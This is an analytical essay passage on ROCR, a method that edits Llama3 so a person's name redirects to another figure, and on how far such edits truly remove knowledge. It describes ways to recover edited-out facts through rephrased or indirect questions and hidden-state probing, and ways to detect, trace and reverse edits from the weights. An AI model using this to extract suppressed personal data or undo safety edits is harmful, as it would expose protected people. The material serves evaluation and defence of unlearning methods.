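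Solving for all hundred at once reduces this to 50%, which is still far too much. Using a hundred different destinations whose shifts are at right angles would help more, because leaks in different directions add up to less than leaks in the same direction. Their combined length would be about 10% of one shift. However, this would also mean false claims about a hundred people instead of one. Real shifts are neither identical nor at right angles, so the difference between the two approaches is probably smaller.

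The 200 people in ORT would be enough for a first test. A researcher could edit 1, 10, 50 and 200 of them, and compare sequential edits with edits solved as a batch, and a shared destination with separate ones. After the last edit, the researcher would need to retest the first targets, because later edits may have weakened their redirection or pushed them past Trump. The retain questions also need checking, because one target's neighbour may be another target, and forgetting that person would wrongly count as damage.

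The most informative measurement would be to ask the model about people who are neither targets nor their neighbours, and count how often it describes them as a businessman or president. The probability of the correct answer alone wouldn't show whether the model has become less certain or has started to treat everyone as Trump. Hossain and Kagal's results suggest grouping these people by how much they resemble the targets, with novelists and politicians scored separately.

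The test should include Trump himself, because each leak moves him a little further from the targets, and these shifts add up over a hundred edits if the targets have a lot in common. Questions that involve two targets would also be useful. If the edits redirect both King and Christie to Trump, the model may no longer be able to tell them apart. Asked which of them wrote *Carrie*, it might answer as if King, Christie and Trump were the same person.

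Researchers should measure perplexity, free-form recall, reasoning and refusals after each batch of edits, because a model may break suddenly as edits accumulate. Averages over separately edited models can't show when this happens. For a developer with a growing list of edit requests, knowing that point matters more than knowing the average damage from one edit.

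## Is the knowledge removed or only harder to reach?

ROCR changes how the model gets from Stephen King's name to facts about him, but it probably leaves most of those facts in place. In Llama3-8B, it edits one matrix in each of three layers. These matrices hold about 176 million of the model's 8 billion weights, so about 98% of the weights stay unchanged. The developer supplies King's name in five sentences but no facts about him, so the method can't pick out and delete the weights that link him to Portland.

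The edit may erase some information, because it replaces part of what the three matrices return for King's key, and early MLPs supply many of a person's attributes. But it doesn't change the layers above layer 6. It follows from the architecture that if someone restored all the original hidden states after layer 6, the rest of the model would give the same answer as the unedited model.

There is also experimental evidence on fact edits. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), a single mask that switches off selected parts of an edited model reversed over 70% of edits it hadn't been fitted to. The mask mostly removed excess attention and kept the MLP pathways that still encoded the old facts. Applying it during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%, so most of the edits seem to have depended on that excess attention. ROCR may work differently because it doesn't search for a value that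 forces one answer. The study also leaves AlphaEdit, whose projection ROCR uses, to future work.

### Questions that never use the name

If the model is asked where the author of *Carrie* was born, the edit may have little effect, because the edited layers receive the book's key instead of King's. Later layers may then identify the author as King and retrieve his birthplace. Because these layers come after the edited ones, the model could well answer Portland.

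The model might also fail because it has to combine two facts in one pass, regardless of the edit, so a fair test would compare its answers with those of the unedited model. But if the model writes out its steps, it may name King and trigger the edit. It might then place the author in Queens when it writes out its reasoning and in Portland when it answers in one word.

King's pseudonym, Richard Bachman, is a name with its own key, so a developer could redirect it with a second edit. But there is no complete list of the ways to describe King, and many of them, such as "Tabitha King's husband", contain another person's name that the developer wouldn't want to redirect.

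A question can also describe a person and ask for the name. If someone asks which horror writer was born in Portland in 1947, the answer is King, and the edit can act on his name only after the model has written it. This matters more for a private person. Redirecting her name may stop the model from giving her address, but someone who asks who lives at that address might still get her name.

ORT doesn't measure any of this. The sample questions that Ye and colleagues print for its four formats all name King, and none of the formats is designed to omit the name. They already used a Gemini model to convert questions between formats, so they could have it replace the name with a description in each of the 2,879 direct questions about the targets. That would add a fifth format that tests the same knowledge.

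### The users ROCR is meant to stop

The attacker in ORT only varies the format of ordinary questions and, like a user of a commercial chatbot, can't see the model's weights or hidden states. Ye and colleagues call this a very weak adversary. The choice is reasonable for showing that older methods fail even against ordinary questions, but ORT scores give little evidence of how well a method resists people who try harder.

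The paper goes a little beyond this with five prompts that it calls adversarial, all for the redirection from King to Trump:

- Two present the user as an admirer of King or of horror fiction.
- One first gives a correct answer about King's childhood, then asks for his father's first name.
- Two put hints about King's work or awards before the question.

None of the five replies reveals the correct answer, and neither do the other published answers. Only two of the five answer the question, giving Queens as the birthplace and Fred as the father. The other three break off before naming a book, a pseudonym or a birthplace, so they don't show what the model would have said next. The question about the father is also an awkward choice, because King's father was called Donald. If the model had replied "Donald", it would have been unclear whether it had recalled King's father or named the destination.

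Five examples also can't establish that such prompts rarely reveal the answer. Even if 45% of them did, there would be about a 5% chance that none of five randomly chosen prompts would reveal it. These five weren't chosen at random, and all of them contain at least "King".

### Recovering facts after an edit

There seems to be no published attempt to recover knowledge from a model edited with ROCR. The closest evidence is on fact edits. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and MEMIT to delete single facts from GPT-J and then tried to recover them. They counted a fact as recovered if the correct answer was among 20 candidates. This is a reasonable criterion, since someone looking for a phone number could try all 20.

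One set of edits changed the model's answer to the word "dummy", and another changed it to a specific false answer, which is closer to what ROCR produces. The table shows how often Patil and colleagues recovered the correct answer from the model's hidden states, using the better of two techniques, and from its replies to rephrased questions.

| Facts and editor | "Dummy": hidden states | "Dummy": rephrased questions | False answer: hidden states | False answer: rephrased questions |
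|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, ROME | 38% | 29% | 99.8% | 20% |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 73% | 49% | 99% | 36% |
| ZsRE, ROME | 59% | 13% | 45% | 10% |
| ZsRE, MEMIT | 89% | 29% | 90% | 33% |

The edits had looked successful by the usual measures. The ROME edits that inserted "dummy" on CounterFact lowered accuracy on random other facts by less than one percentage point. Inserting a false answer made the fact somewhat harder to recover by rephrasing in three of the four rows, but on CounterFact the correct answer was still almost completely recoverable from the hidden states.

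Some of these recoveries may be lucky guesses, since 20 candidates could cover most plausible answers to a question about someone's native language. But with ROME and "dummy" on CounterFact, a single candidate was enough 18% of the time.

Patil and colleagues also changed the edits to remove traces of the answer from the intermediate hidden states. On CounterFact, this cut the share of facts recoverable from the hidden states after a ROME edit from 38% to 2.4%, but rephrasing the question still recovered 28%. Including paraphrases in the edit didn't help unless the edit was so strong that accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by about 28 points, and no defence worked against every kind of recovery.

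ROCR might do better on rephrased questions, as long as they keep the name. I'm less optimistic about the hidden states, because ROME edited layer 6 of GPT-J, about as early as ROCR's edits, and traces still remained in later layers.

In ROCR's own multiple-choice results, the edited Llama3 still gave the correct letter a 54% probability, which also suggests that much of the knowledge remains usable.

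### Finding and undoing an edit

An edit can leave traces in the weights as well as in the hidden states. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef and colleagues trained a model to predict the inserted answer from the edited weights, without the original weights or the edited question. For ROME edits to Llama3, its predictions were correct 96% of the time, and 91% of the time for types of facts that weren't in its training data. For AlphaEdit, accuracy was below 3%.

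They also tried to reverse edits without the original weights. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces that can be ordered by size, and a ROME edit tends to end up in the largest few. Removing the 15 largest pieces from the edited matrix in Llama3 restored the original model's next token in 80% of cases, and scores on six general language tasks stayed about the same as before the reversal. AlphaEdit edits were again harder to reverse. The best result on Llama3 was 64%, which required removing 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix, more than half of the total.

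ROCR would probably resemble AlphaEdit here, because it uses the same kind of projection, its weight change is limited in size, and it has no single inserted answer to find. This is a prediction, as Youssef and colleagues didn't test ROCR.

An auditor who has the original weights can subtract them from the edited weights to see which matrices changed. A rank-one change in each of three neighbouring layers would strongly suggest a deliberate edit. Without the original weights, the auditor needs a detector. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports high accuracy for detectors of ROME and MEMIT edits, but these detectors need training for each method and generalise poorly to others. A detector not trained on ROCR edits could easily miss one.

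Finding an edit could help a regulator check that a developer made only the changes it announced, but it wouldn't show that the knowledge is gone. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* found that an edit can leak the data it was supposed to erase, so finding the edit can also harm the people it was meant to protect.

A developer who redirects the wrong person can easily undo the mistake by restoring a saved copy of the original weights. Storing the edit itself also works, apart from small rounding errors. The whole change consists of three pairs of vectors with a total of 55,296 numbers, which take up about 110 kilobytes at the usual precision.

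Undoing one of several edits is harder. In the earlier example of King and another horror writer with overlapping keys, the developer edited King first, which also moved the other writer 54% of the way to Trump. The second edit moved that writer only another 41%. If the developer subtracts King's edit, the other writer's redirection drops from 95% to 41%. Returning to the original model and solving again for the remaining targets would be safer.

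### Unlearning and untraining

Whether it matters that the knowledge is still there depends on what the developer is trying to achieve. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the examples in the forget set, and $\mathcal A(D)$ the model that training on $D$ produces. Untraining should give a model that is indistinguishable from

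$$\mathcal A(D \setminus S)$$

which is a model trained without those particular examples. Unlearning in their narrower sense should match

$$\mathcal A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the concept, including those the developer didn't list.

If $S$ is one interview with King, untraining should change almost nothing, because the model could learn his birthplace from thousands of other texts. Unlearning King should produce a model like one that has never read about him. Triantafillou and colleagues classify deleting a user's data for privacy as untraining and removing dangerous knowledge as unlearning.

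Training involves chance, so "indistinguishable" refers to probabilities. In the standard definition of untraining, an algorithm $\mathcal U$ must satisfy, for every set $Q$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal U \in Q] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal A(D\setminus S) \in Q] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, if retraining gives a model in $Q$ 10% of the time, the algorithm must do so between about 9% and 11% of the time.

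ROCR fails both standards. Let $Q$ be the set of models that call Stephen King the 45th president. Retraining without one interview, or without any text about King, would almost never produce such a model, but redirecting King to Trump produces one by design. Redirecting King to a less conspicuous concept wouldn't solve the problem, because ROCR doesn't use the training examples and can't estimate what the model would be like without them.

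This isn't necessarily a defect. Triantafillou and colleagues treat model editing as separate from unlearning, and count an edit as successful if the model behaves as intended. ROCR is closer to model editing, but it shares one aim with unlearning, since it has to generalise from five sentences to every mention of the target.

### Which purposes could redirection serve?

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three levels of forgetting. Behavioural suppression stops the model from expressing the knowledge under ordinary prompts, attenuation weakens its internal representation, and true forgetting makes the model match one retrained without the data. They consider suppression enough to keep a model from reproducing copyrighted text under standard conditions, but ask for attenuation for memorised personal data and true forgetting for hazardous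 knowledge. None of the methods they review achieves true forgetting.

ROCR falls between the first two levels. It changes the internal representation when the name appears but may do almost nothing otherwise.

**Everyday suppression** is the most plausible use. People who use a hosted chatbot can't inspect its hidden states or compare its weights with an earlier version, so they can't use many of the recovery methods described above. Rephrased and indirect questions still work in an ordinary chat, but the provider can watch for repeated attempts. Suppression may be enough if the aim is just to keep a topic out of normal conversation.

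However, a provider that controls the server could also use a filter that recognises questions about King and declines to answer, which avoids making false claims. Redirection has a clearer advantage when the model runs on someone else's computer and its users have little reason to probe it. For example, a fantasy game might include a small model that voices its characters, and the studio might want them to mistake a real country for a fictional one. The studio wants invented answers in this case, and an occasional failure does little harm.

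Redirection is a poor way to meet privacy duties. It could quickly reduce how often a model reveals a person's details while the developer prepares a version trained without them. But it doesn't remove the influence of that person's data, and the model may still connect their address to their name. Telling the person that the developer has deleted their data would be misleading.

**Hazardous knowledge in open-weight models** needs much stronger protection than ROCR offers. Anyone with the weights can examine the hidden states, look for the edit or train the model further. A dangerous procedure also often has no single name to redirect. And an edit is pointless if the original weights are already public, as Meta's Llama3 weights are, because anyone can download the unedited model.
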